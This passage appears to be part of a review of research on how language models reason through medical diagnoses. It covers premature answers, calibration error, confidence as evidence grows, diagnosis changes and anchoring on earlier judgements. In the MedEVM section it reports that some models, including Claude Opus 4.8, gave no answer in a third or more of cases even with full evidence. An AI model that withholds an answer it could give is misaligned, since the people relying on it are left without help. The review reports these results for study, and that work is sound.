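A striking first impression can also stop a model from ordering tests at all. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a single case of this, in a patient with fever, a cough and worsening fatigue. Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia and requested no laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia. A blood count would have shown the abnormal cells and could have corrected the diagnosis.

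### Answering when no answer is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use "premature closure" more broadly than doctors do. They apply it to any answer or specific advice a model gives when it should have asked for more information, admitted uncertainty, sent the patient to urgent care or refused. They tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model gave one reply per question, so the study doesn't show how answers develop over turns.

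In the first test, Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told the models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time, and 53% to 82% of the time on 245 questions from African medical schools. This shows a strong tendency to answer, but the failure differs slightly from the one MINT measures. The models had the full description of the patient and lacked only a correct option, so waiting for more evidence would not have helped.

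The second test is closer to an unfinished conversation. It used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. Some questions lacked information a doctor would want. The models answered without asking for more in 73% to 96% of cases when such a question showed no sign of danger, but failed in only 5% to 36% when it was potentially urgent.

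Handler and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise urgency because their training data and fine-tuning contain many signs of it, but that noticing missing information is a different skill. They call this one possible explanation and did not test it.

The scoring may explain part of the difference. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification, and failed an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A reply that named a likely cause and then told the patient to go to hospital would therefore fail on a low-risk question but pass on an urgent one. The standard prompt also included a request for a "clear, direct" response, which does little to encourage a model to reply with a question.

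Handler and colleagues also used 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers, and the models gave an unsafe answer 59% to 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on these questions but the highest on the MedQA questions with no correct option. A model's readiness to answer therefore depends a lot on the task, so a good result on one test does little to predict the result on another.

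When Handler and colleagues gave the models a stronger instruction to abstain unless they were highly confident, the average rate of wrong choices on the altered MedQA questions fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3's rate fell the most, from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on the unaltered questions.

### Early assumptions outside medicine

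Models also answer too early in ordinary conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on programming, mathematics and four other kinds of task, revealing the instructions a piece at a time. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete original instruction. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score. The models weren't told that more information was coming, so this test measures their default behaviour, not whether they obey an instruction to wait.

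In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues grouped the programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The other four tasks couldn't be compared this way because models usually attempted a full answer at the first turn.

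This is better evidence of lasting harm than MINT's 20-point gap. Laban and colleagues scored the best answer in the whole conversation, so a model that answered early could try again with more information. They hypothesize that the model fills the gaps with assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. But the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have been harder for some other reason.

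Laban and colleagues also argue that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. In their test, giving instructions in pieces lowered the average score from 90% to 65%, or by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation with five mostly different models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. If the earlier replies had caused most of the drop, removing them should have restored most of the lost score, but the average gain over 2,973 conversations was only 0.027 on the same scale.

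Earlier replies did matter in some conversations. Of 237 that had gone badly, 64% improved when the researchers replaced a single earlier reply. That figure overstates the replies' influence, because the researchers tried replacing each one in turn and every attempt was another chance to improve. Removing all the earlier replies helped so little on average that reliance on them is unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for these tasks, none of which was a medical diagnosis.

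Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame premature answers on the way developers train chatbots. Developers reward helpful replies and often penalise evasive ones, which encourages a model to guess what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when it received complete instructions at once, but 48.5% when they were spread over several turns. When another model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%.

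The recovery shows that the model could do much more with the same information when someone organised it, as GPT-3.5 could in *MediQ*. It doesn't show that training for helpfulness causes early answers, because Liu and colleagues did not vary the training. Their explanation also fits Med42-70B poorly, because that model answered at the first turn in MINT even though the instructions made waiting the helpful thing to do. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is penalised for evasive replies, and compare how soon each one answers.

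## Whether confidence follows the evidence

A model that names a diagnosis too soon may be too sure of it, or it may be unsure and answer anyway. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure the model's confidence, which they do in three ways.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model is told that the woman in the ambulance is confused and diabetic, and it answers "low blood sugar". Researchers can measure its confidence in that answer in three ways. The simplest is stated confidence, where they ask the model how sure it is and it replies with a number such as 85%. The second is token probability. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers with access to these probabilities can look up the probability of the words "low blood sugar". The third is agreement, which is how often the model gives the same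 diagnosis when asked the same question, say, 20 times with some randomness in the replies.

None of these is the probability that the woman has low blood sugar. Doctors call the probability of a disease before a test result the pre-test probability, and it depends on the patient's findings and on how common the disease is in similar patients. Stated confidence is text the model generates, and it may not match that probability. A token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, and agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer.

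*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how the last two can mislead. One model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. It gave the first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", a very low probability, but the other four were almost certain once that was written, so the average probability was 0.754. In another example, the patient reports only general symptoms, such as fever, that could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has learned to favour flu will answer "flu" nearly every time, so agreement is high although the evidence is weak.

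Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, compared token probabilities and stated confidence with the diagnoses of 660 hospital patients. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, each patient's vital signs and laboratory results as text, and asked about sepsis, an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. A useful score should usually be higher for a patient who has the disease than for one who doesn't. Token probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 49.9% of the time and stated confidence did so 50.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The token probabilities barely varied between patients, all falling between 0.323 and 0.337.

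Those models are old, and a long list of laboratory values is an awkward input for a language model. Results on medical exam questions are better. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, token probabilities were generally closer to the models' accuracy than stated confidence was. For GPT-4o, both measures were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, while the small model Phi-3-Mini was off by more than 40. But an exam question describes the whole case at once, so these results don't show what happens when the evidence is incomplete.

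### Calibration error

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, so that one bin might hold all predictions between 0.9 and 1. With n(m) for the number of predictions in bin m:

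ECE = sum over all bins of (n(m) / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model makes 20 diagnoses. It is 95% confident in ten of them and gets seven right, and 55% confident in the other ten and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 25 and 5 percentage points, and each bin holds half of the diagnoses, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15%.

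A model's confidence can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. For sepsis, the token probabilities in Gao and colleagues' study had an ECE of 0.07, slightly lower than the 0.09 of a conventional program trained on the same records. The model gave everyone a probability of about a third, which was fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis but didn't help a doctor decide which patients had it.

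Calculating ECE over all turns together can also hide errors. If a model is 70% confident throughout a conversation, but right 50% of the time in early turns and 90% in later ones, its overall ECE can be zero even though it is overconfident early and underconfident later. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) therefore proposes calculating ECE separately for each turn.

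### Confidence as the evidence grows

Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in 583 cases from three collections. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with it, and the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy was at least 0.98 in every collection. The share of GPT-4.1's replies that gave its most common answer tracked accuracy less dependably, with a correlation of only about 0.1 in a collection of synthetic patients.

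The high correlation for stated confidence is encouraging, but it compares averages at only six levels of information. It shows that confidence rose with accuracy, but doesn't show whether the two matched. A model whose confidence rose from 80% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 10% to 60% could have the same correlation. In the cases based on exam questions, stated confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses.

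*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) directly varied the strength of the evidence in 45 invented cases. Each case pointed to Alzheimer's-type decline, pointed to memory and thinking problems caused by depression, or was balanced between the two. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, saw each case with three different prompts. Its average stated confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when it was balanced and some information was missing.

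In the cases with a correct answer, the model was underconfident overall. It was right 93.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 78.4%. Its ECE of 15% came entirely from underconfidence, which the formula counts the same as overconfidence. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer's-type decline came with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those trials used just three cases, so they are only weak evidence that conflicting evidence causes overconfidence.

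Confidence can also rise because a conversation gets longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with guessing games, including one in which models identified a city from a series of clues. They replaced some clues with an exchange that contained no information, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. They then asked the models whether their guess was true and measured the probability they gave to answering yes. After the empty exchange, that probability rose by about 15 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 12 for Llama-3.1-8B.

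Zhang and colleagues also asked the models whether the clues were enough to show that the guess was the only correct answer. With this question, confidence fell by 11 to 21 points after the empty exchange in three of the four models. Asking whether there is enough evidence may therefore work better than asking whether the answer is right. But it is not fully reliable, because Qwen2.5-72B's confidence also fell by 13 points after a genuine clue.

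### More confidence in the diagnoses that models kept

In an oral medical exam, the examiner may describe a patient and have the student ask for findings and tests before giving a diagnosis. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) gave six models a simulated version of this exam, using about a thousand cases based on published reports. Each model questioned and examined a simulated patient and gave provisional diagnoses with a confidence for each. It then ordered tests and gave its final diagnoses.

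Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 17% of cases before the tests and 35% after them, while its average confidence rose from 45% to 77%. When it received all the information at once, it was correct in 69% of cases. The gap between 77% and 35% overstates its overconfidence, because the 35% counts only exact matches to a diagnostic code, not close alternatives.

The problem was clearer for diagnoses that a model kept after seeing the test results. Average confidence in these rose by 5 to 12 percentage points in five of the six models and did not change in Grok 3 Mini. Chiu and colleagues report that confidence tended to rise whether the kept diagnosis was right or wrong, which they call a form of confirmation bias. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Maverick did somewhat better, because their confidence tended to rise more when their accuracy improved.

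Some increase in confidence is reasonable even for a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. A model drops the diagnoses that the test results count against, so the ones it keeps are at least consistent with those results. But if it ordered the wrong tests, this consistency is little reason for more confidence. Chiu and colleagues ran each model only once, so they can't show how much these changes vary between runs.

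### Marking the point where the evidence is enough

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEVM, a test that marks the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient in each of 1,050 published case reports. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses, made up of the confirmed one and nine plausible alternatives that GPT-5.4 proposed. The model sees the candidates at the start and then receives about 26 observations, one per turn. After each observation it either waits or answers. An answer ends the case, and never answering counts as a failure.

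The sufficiency boundary is the earliest turn at which the evidence singles out the correct diagnosis among the candidates. Write C(t) for the set of candidates that are compatible with the evidence up to turn t, and y for the correct diagnosis. The boundary t* is then:

t* = the smallest t for which C(t) contains only y

In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing the hearing in his right ear for a year. The first eight observations include an old ear operation, a thickened eardrum and muddy material in the middle ear, which all fit several candidate diagnoses. The ninth is a tissue sample showing a tangle of branching fungal threads. Only a fungus ball in the middle ear explains it, so the boundary is turn 9.

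An answer before the boundary is premature, even if it is correct. An answer at the boundary turn is on time, and a later one is delayed. A wrong answer at the boundary is a diagnostic error, not a timing error. Fang and colleagues had left the models in MINT to judge when they had enough information, but MedEVM's instructions tell the model to answer as soon as the evidence rules out every other candidate. The instructions also allow it to exclude candidates with "adequate confidence", which leaves some room for judgement.

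This is a strict standard. The boundary comes at turn 21.3 on average, more than four fifths of the way through a case, partly because Feng and colleagues selected reports that included advanced confirmatory tests. Doctors often have to act before they have excluded every alternative, so an answer scored as premature in MedEVM would not always be unreasonable in practice.

The main weakness of MedEVM is that language models set the boundaries. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 marked each case separately, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three chose the same turn. Another model then checked the result. All three models can still make the same mistake about what rules out a disease, and requiring exact agreement favours cases with an obvious turning point. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% accurately annotated.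 The boundaries they chose themselves typically varied by slightly less than one turn, so being early or late by a single turn means little.

### Answering too early and waiting too long

Feng and colleagues tested nine models without letting them write out any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of the 1,050 cases that the models answered at each point.

| Model | Before the boundary | At the boundary | After the boundary | Never |
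|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 34 |
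| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 31 |

The smallest Qwen3 model almost always answered early, but the largest did so more often than the 32-billion-parameter one. If answers up to two turns before the boundary count as on time, the early rates for the four Qwen3 sizes fall to 96.0%, 63.7%, 21.6% and 33.5%. Small errors in the boundaries therefore can't explain most of the early answers.

The smallest model's accuracy is further evidence that it answered too soon, and this evidence doesn't depend on the boundaries. Only 10.9% of its answers were correct, about what it would get by choosing at random from ten candidates. The 14-billion-parameter model got 30.5% right. The two larger Qwen3 models got 59.2% and 55.4% right in the cases they answered, so at least some of their early answers may have been sensible guesses.

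The models least prone to answering too early often failed to answer at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models gave no answer in about a third of cases, even after seeing every observation. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11.3% of cases but gave no answer in 59.8%. An ambulance crew using such a model would often get no suggestion.

### Knowing the diagnosis and deciding to answer

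The models might time their answers badly because they don't know enough medicine to recognise the diagnosis. To check this, Feng and colleagues measured which candidate each model favoured at every turn, including turns at which it chose to wait. They did this in a copy of the conversation, which kept the measurement from affecting the model's real decision. In the copy, they wrote the start of the model's reply, up to just before the letter of a diagnosis, and recorded the probability the model gave each of the ten letters. They then scaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If C has a probability of 0.24 and all ten letters together have 0.60, C scores 0.40.

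At the sufficiency boundary, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability between 0.70 and 0.86. They could usually recognise the right diagnosis once they had enough evidence, so missing knowledge does not fully explain their bad timing. Kimi K2.6 reached the boundary without answering in 83% of cases, but it answered at that turn in only 44% of cases.

The averages of 0.70 to 0.86 leave out every case that a model had already answered, because an early answer ends the case. For the smallest Qwen3 model, only about nine of the 1,050 cases remained. The cases that a model answered early may also be harder for it even with enough evidence. However, many wrong answers became right when Feng and colleagues forced models to wait, which suggests that the models could have diagnosed many of those cases correctly too.

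A model's stated confidence may also leave out some of what influences its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four diagnostic tasks, such as detecting heart disease. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout for the probability that a patient had the disease. In a separate conversation, they had the same model diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the model's decision would not improve predictions of who was ill.

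In every combination of model and task, the model's decision contained information about who was ill that its stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. For the stronger models, stated probability is therefore a fairly good but incomplete summary of what they use to decide. A rule that lets a model answer only above a certain stated confidence would not use the remaining information.

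### Thinking before answering

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they reply. When Feng and colleagues turned it on for seven of the nine models, all seven answered early more often, although the researchers had thought it might improve their timing. The figures are percentages, and accuracy covers only the cases that a model answered.

| Model | Early answers, thinking off | Early answers, thinking on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | ECE, off | ECE, on |
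|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 99.1 | 99.7 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.6 | 99.7 | 30.5 | 12.0 | 78.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 35.3 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 13.9 | 55.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 49.7 | 99.6 | 55.4 | 17.3 | 66.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 41.0 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 36.6 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 74.4 |
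| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

With thinking on, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered almost all cases early, up from about a third, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%, not much better than guessing. Even if answers up to two turns early are counted as on time, the early rates with thinking on are still 85.5% to 98.4%. The ambulance models also answered sooner when Ge and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, although the two larger ones did not become more confident in their first diagnosis.

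ECE rose in all seven models too, but the size of that rise is harder to interpret. When thinking was on, Feng and colleagues measured the probabilities of the ten letters after the model had written its reasoning. If the reasoning ends in a diagnosis of fungus ball, the matching letter is almost certain to come next, whether or not the diagnosis is right. In the six Qwen models, the most probable letter was on average at least 99 percentage points ahead of the next one.

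In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that reasoning usually made models more accurate at answering questions about images, but made their token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one example, a model became much more confident in a wrong length of three inches as its reasoning approached that answer. Agreement across ten replies remained a good guide to whether an answer was right, and often became a better one, because the model reasoned afresh for each reply and could reach a different conclusion.

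The ECE figures also cover different parts of the cases. Feng and colleagues pooled all the turns they measured, and a case contributes no turns after the model answers. With thinking on, most late turns are missing, and only 3 to 51 cases per model reached the boundary. Part of the rise in ECE may come from comparing mostly early turns with a mixture of early and late ones.

Other studies have linked longer reasoning to overconfidence, though not in diagnosis. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. The models became more overconfident when they were allowed to reason for longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models on trick problems, with the caveat that it may not hold generally. Feng and colleagues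 used only token probabilities, so their results show that thinking made models answer too early, but not how much more confident it made them. To estimate this for MedEVM, researchers could let a model reason about the same observations several times and count how often it reached the same diagnosis.

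## When new findings change the diagnosis

A diagnosis should change when a new finding makes another illness more likely than the one named so far. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the shift. Write P(D) for the probability of diagnosis D before the finding, and P(F | D) for the chance of finding F in a patient who has D. The probability of D after the finding is:

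P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) / (the sum of this product over all candidate diagnoses)

### When a finding should reverse the diagnosis

Suppose the ambulance crew thinks the woman's confusion has a 55% chance of being caused by a stroke, 25% by low blood sugar and 20% by an overdose. A paramedic checks her face for the one-sided droop that strokes often cause and finds none. Suppose also that half of all stroke patients have no droop, and that low blood sugar and overdose never cause one. Multiplying each probability by the chance of finding no droop gives 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 for stroke, 0.25 for low blood sugar and 0.20 for an overdose. Dividing each by their sum, 0.725, gives 38%, 34% and 28%. Stroke is now less likely than before, but it is still the most likely diagnosis.

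If the paramedic had instead measured her blood glucose at 38, the leading diagnosis should have changed at once. The table shows both updates from the same starting point. All the numbers are invented.

| Diagnosis | Before | Chance of no droop | After no droop | Chance of a reading of 38 | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 55% | 0.5 | 38% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Low blood sugar | 25% | 1 | 34% | 0.95 | 97% |
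| Overdose | 20% | 1 | 28% | 0.01 | 1% |

A model that switched from stroke to low blood sugar because the patient's face didn't droop would be overreacting, even though low blood sugar is the right answer in this case and scoring would count the switch as a correction. It would be better to keep stroke with much less confidence, or to defer.

The number of changes can't show that a model made a mistake either. One of the imaginary models at the start of this story answered stroke, then low blood sugar, then overdose, then low blood sugar again. A careful doctor could have given the same answers, because each new fact favoured the diagnosis the model named next.

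### Corrections and losses in MINT

Fang and colleagues compared each model's first and last diagnosis in MINT, their test that gives models exam cases in pieces. They counted how often a wrong first diagnosis became right and how often a right one became wrong. They also report a flip rate for each model, which seems to be the share of cases in which it changed its answer at all. The table gives the percentages for the MedQA cases. The last two columns combine these rates with each model's first-answer accuracy.

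| Model | Flip rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Other changes | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 26.7 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 85 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.3 | 30.9 | 3.5 | 17.9 | 80 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 30.1 | 18.9 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 80 | 2 |
| Med42-70B | 58.3 | 34.2 | 4.3 | 19.8 | 56 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 |
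| Med42-8B | 54.3 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 25.1 | 32 | 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.0 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 56.2 | 26 | 62 |
| MedGemma-27B | 14.8 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 24 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 22 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.2 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 15 | 44 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3 | 5 |

When GPT-5-mini changed its answer, it mostly corrected itself, going from wrong to right in about 119 cases and from right to wrong in about ten. Qwen2.5-3B went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, 16.0% against 9.6%, and did so in all five of MINT's case collections. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer as often as Qwen2.5-3B, so the two look equally unstable by flip rate alone, but GPT-OSS-20B went from wrong to right nearly nine times as often as from right to wrong.

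About half of Qwen2.5-3B's changes fit neither description. The model may have moved from one wrong diagnosis to another, or left the right one and come back to it. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, returned to the right diagnosis less often than it began and ended wrong. It was right at both the start and the end in only about 12% of cases, so returns to the right diagnosis can explain at most 12 of its 56 percentage points of other changes. In the remaining 44 or more, it began wrong, changed its answer at least once and ended wrong.

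Fang and colleagues tested the same MedQA cases in 8, 12 and 16 turns, apparently with GPT-5-mini, and the flip rate stayed between 27% and 29%. Right-to-wrong changes stayed below 2%. Only the 4-turn version had a lower flip rate, 20.7%. If the model switched at random, more turns would mean more switches, so its changes seem to depend more on what it has learned about the patient than on how often it has to reply. Fang and colleagues don't report this comparison for the small models that switched most.

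MINT's instructions favour keeping an answer, because a model that has already answered must repeat that answer if it waits and must use a separate "change" action to replace it. The flip rates might be higher if the model had to name a diagnosis from scratch at every turn.

### Wrong diagnoses that stay wrong

A model in MINT eventually receives every fact in the case. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) instead had a model request the facts itself, using 181 cases that it had diagnosed correctly when shown the full case. The model started from the patient's opening complaint and made six requests for information. A matching program returned at most one fact for each request. After every request, Ling asked for a diagnosis in a new conversation with the facts collected so far but none of the earlier diagnoses. The main text names GPT-5.5 as the model, but according to the detailed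 methods, the model was DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.5 graded the answers.

Each case has six diagnoses and therefore five steps from one diagnosis to the next, for 905 steps in all. Of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (90.8%) also ended with a wrong one. Of the 275 that began with the right diagnosis, 259 (94.2%) kept it. This looks like the opposite of the instability in the ambulance dialogues.

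The 90.8% of wrong diagnoses that stayed wrong includes many steps at which the model had no reason to change its diagnosis. In 300 of the 630 cases, the request returned no fact or one the model already had, and the diagnosis stayed wrong every time. When the request returned a new fact, 272 of 330 wrong diagnoses (82.4%) stayed wrong and 58 became right.

A model can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another. In one of Ling's cases, a 22-year-old man has had a painful, swollen ring finger for two days. The model first diagnosed a skin infection, then an infected joint. Ling counts this as a wrong-to-wrong step, the same as if the diagnosis hadn't changed. The man had torn a tendon. His finger had caught in another player's jersey, and he could no longer bend the fingertip. The model's six requests uncovered neither of these facts, though it made the right diagnosis when Ling supplied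 both. Ling doesn't report how many of the 572 wrong-to-wrong steps involved a change like this, so the 90.8% doesn't show how often the model kept the same wrong diagnosis.

Many of the new facts were also weak evidence. Ling showed the model each complete case, without the answer, and had it rank the facts by how useful they were for the diagnosis. When the top-ranked fact arrived after a wrong diagnosis, the next diagnosis was still wrong in 15 of 38 cases. It was still wrong in 33 of 53 for facts ranked second or third, and in 58 of 68 for facts ranked fourth to sixth. The model corrected itself more often when the evidence was better, but in 64.6% of all cases its requests never uncovered the top-ranked fact.

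Ling then gave the model the missing top-ranked fact in 114 cases that it still had wrong after three requests. This corrected 19 of them, while adding some other unseen fact from the same case corrected six. In 53 of the 114, the model could make the right diagnosis from only the opening complaint and the top-ranked fact. Yet when it also had the facts from its first three requests, it diagnosed only 18 of those 53 correctly.

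So the findings the model already had could keep it from correcting a wrong diagnosis, even though it never saw its earlier answers. The size of this effect is uncertain. In a later experiment with a different set of 33 cases, the top-ranked fact corrected 13 diagnoses after three requests, a much higher rate. Some changes are also due to chance, because when Ling repeated diagnoses with the same evidence, about one in ten switched between right and wrong.

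Even strong evidence can lead to a new mistake. A 50-year-old man with a two-month cough had Valley fever, a fungal infection that people catch in the deserts of the American Southwest. The model first diagnosed a harmless irritation of the airways. It changed the diagnosis to Valley fever when Ling added that the man had been hiking near Phoenix, but to pneumonia caused by a different fungus when Ling instead added a positive laboratory stain for fungi.

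Part of the gap between Ling's results and GPT-5-mini's much better results in MINT comes from different ways of counting. Ling reports how often a wrong diagnosis becomes right in a single step, while MINT compares the start and end of a whole case. Counted by case, Ling's model was wrong after its first request in 147 cases and later reached the right diagnosis in 52 of them (35%), while GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its wrong first answers. GPT-5-mini also had a much easier task because it was given every fact and a list of answers to choose from. Ling's model had no list and had obtained only 3.5 facts on average by the end.

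### Showing a model its earlier judgement

Ling hid the model's earlier diagnoses, but in an ordinary conversation they remain in the text that a chatbot reads. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, measured the effect of this using the hospital records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half of the patients later went on a ventilator, a machine that breathes for the patient through a tube. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need one within the next day. The model estimated risk rather than making a diagnosis, but the study used real records, while most of this research uses exam questions and role-play.

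Zeng and Zhang had their main model, Qwen3-8B, make 4,580 follow-up estimates twice, once from the current record alone and once with its previous judgement included. Including the previous judgement increased the error in 46.2% of cases, reduced it in 30.3% and made no difference in the rest. It raised the average error by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points in each of the eight models they tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The pattern was almost the same when Qwen3-8B predicted whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

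Some of this harm may come from a general upward shift in the estimates. Seeing its previous judgement raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average, and in at least half of the cases the patient did not go on a ventilator within the day. Raising every estimate would therefore have increased the error more often than it reduced it. The model was also poor at the task to begin with, ranking pairs of cases correctly by risk only 54.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

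A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the model's earlier judgement itself affects its new one. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's record fixed and replaced the model's previous estimate with an invented one. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. Under Bayes' rule, an earlier probability should affect the new one only because it carries information from earlier evidence. Here the model already had a summary of the patient's measurements for the past 24 hours, which covered the whole stay, so the earlier estimate could add no information about the patient.

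The same model relied on its previous answers but also responded to new evidence. When Zeng and Zhang altered the breathing measurements to make a patient look worse, the model's estimate rose in at least 97% of cases. When they made the patient look better, the estimate fell in at least 87%. Larger alterations changed the estimate more, while neutral or repeated information changed it very little.

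The model raised its risk estimate more when findings worsened than it lowered it when they improved. The strongest worsening raised the estimate by 45.2 points on average, while the matching improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Zeng and Zhang adjusted for the fact that a low estimate has little room to fall. After this adjustment, the difference remained for moderate and strong evidence but reversed slightly for the weakest. If the imbalance holds in practice, a model could be slow to lower its estimate for a patient who is recovering. However, the altered records have no real outcomes, so nobody knows how far each estimate should have moved. Falling oxygen levels, for example, might deserve a larger response than rising ones.

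Zeng and Zhang tested two prompts meant to reduce the influence of an earlier judgement on Qwen3-8B. One told the model to assess the current evidence before the earlier judgement, and the other warned that the earlier judgement could be wrong or out of date. Each prompt reduced the earlier estimate's influence by just over one point. Neither reduced the average error, and the warning increased it slightly.

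They had more success with a rule outside the model. The rule kept the estimate influenced by the earlier judgement only when measurements such as oxygen levels had clearly moved in the same direction. Otherwise, it used an estimate made without the earlier judgement. Among the estimates that the earlier judgement made better or worse, the share it made worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule kept only 5.6% of the influenced estimates, and the average error was no lower than if the model had never seen its earlier judgements.

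### Findings that favour the wrong illness

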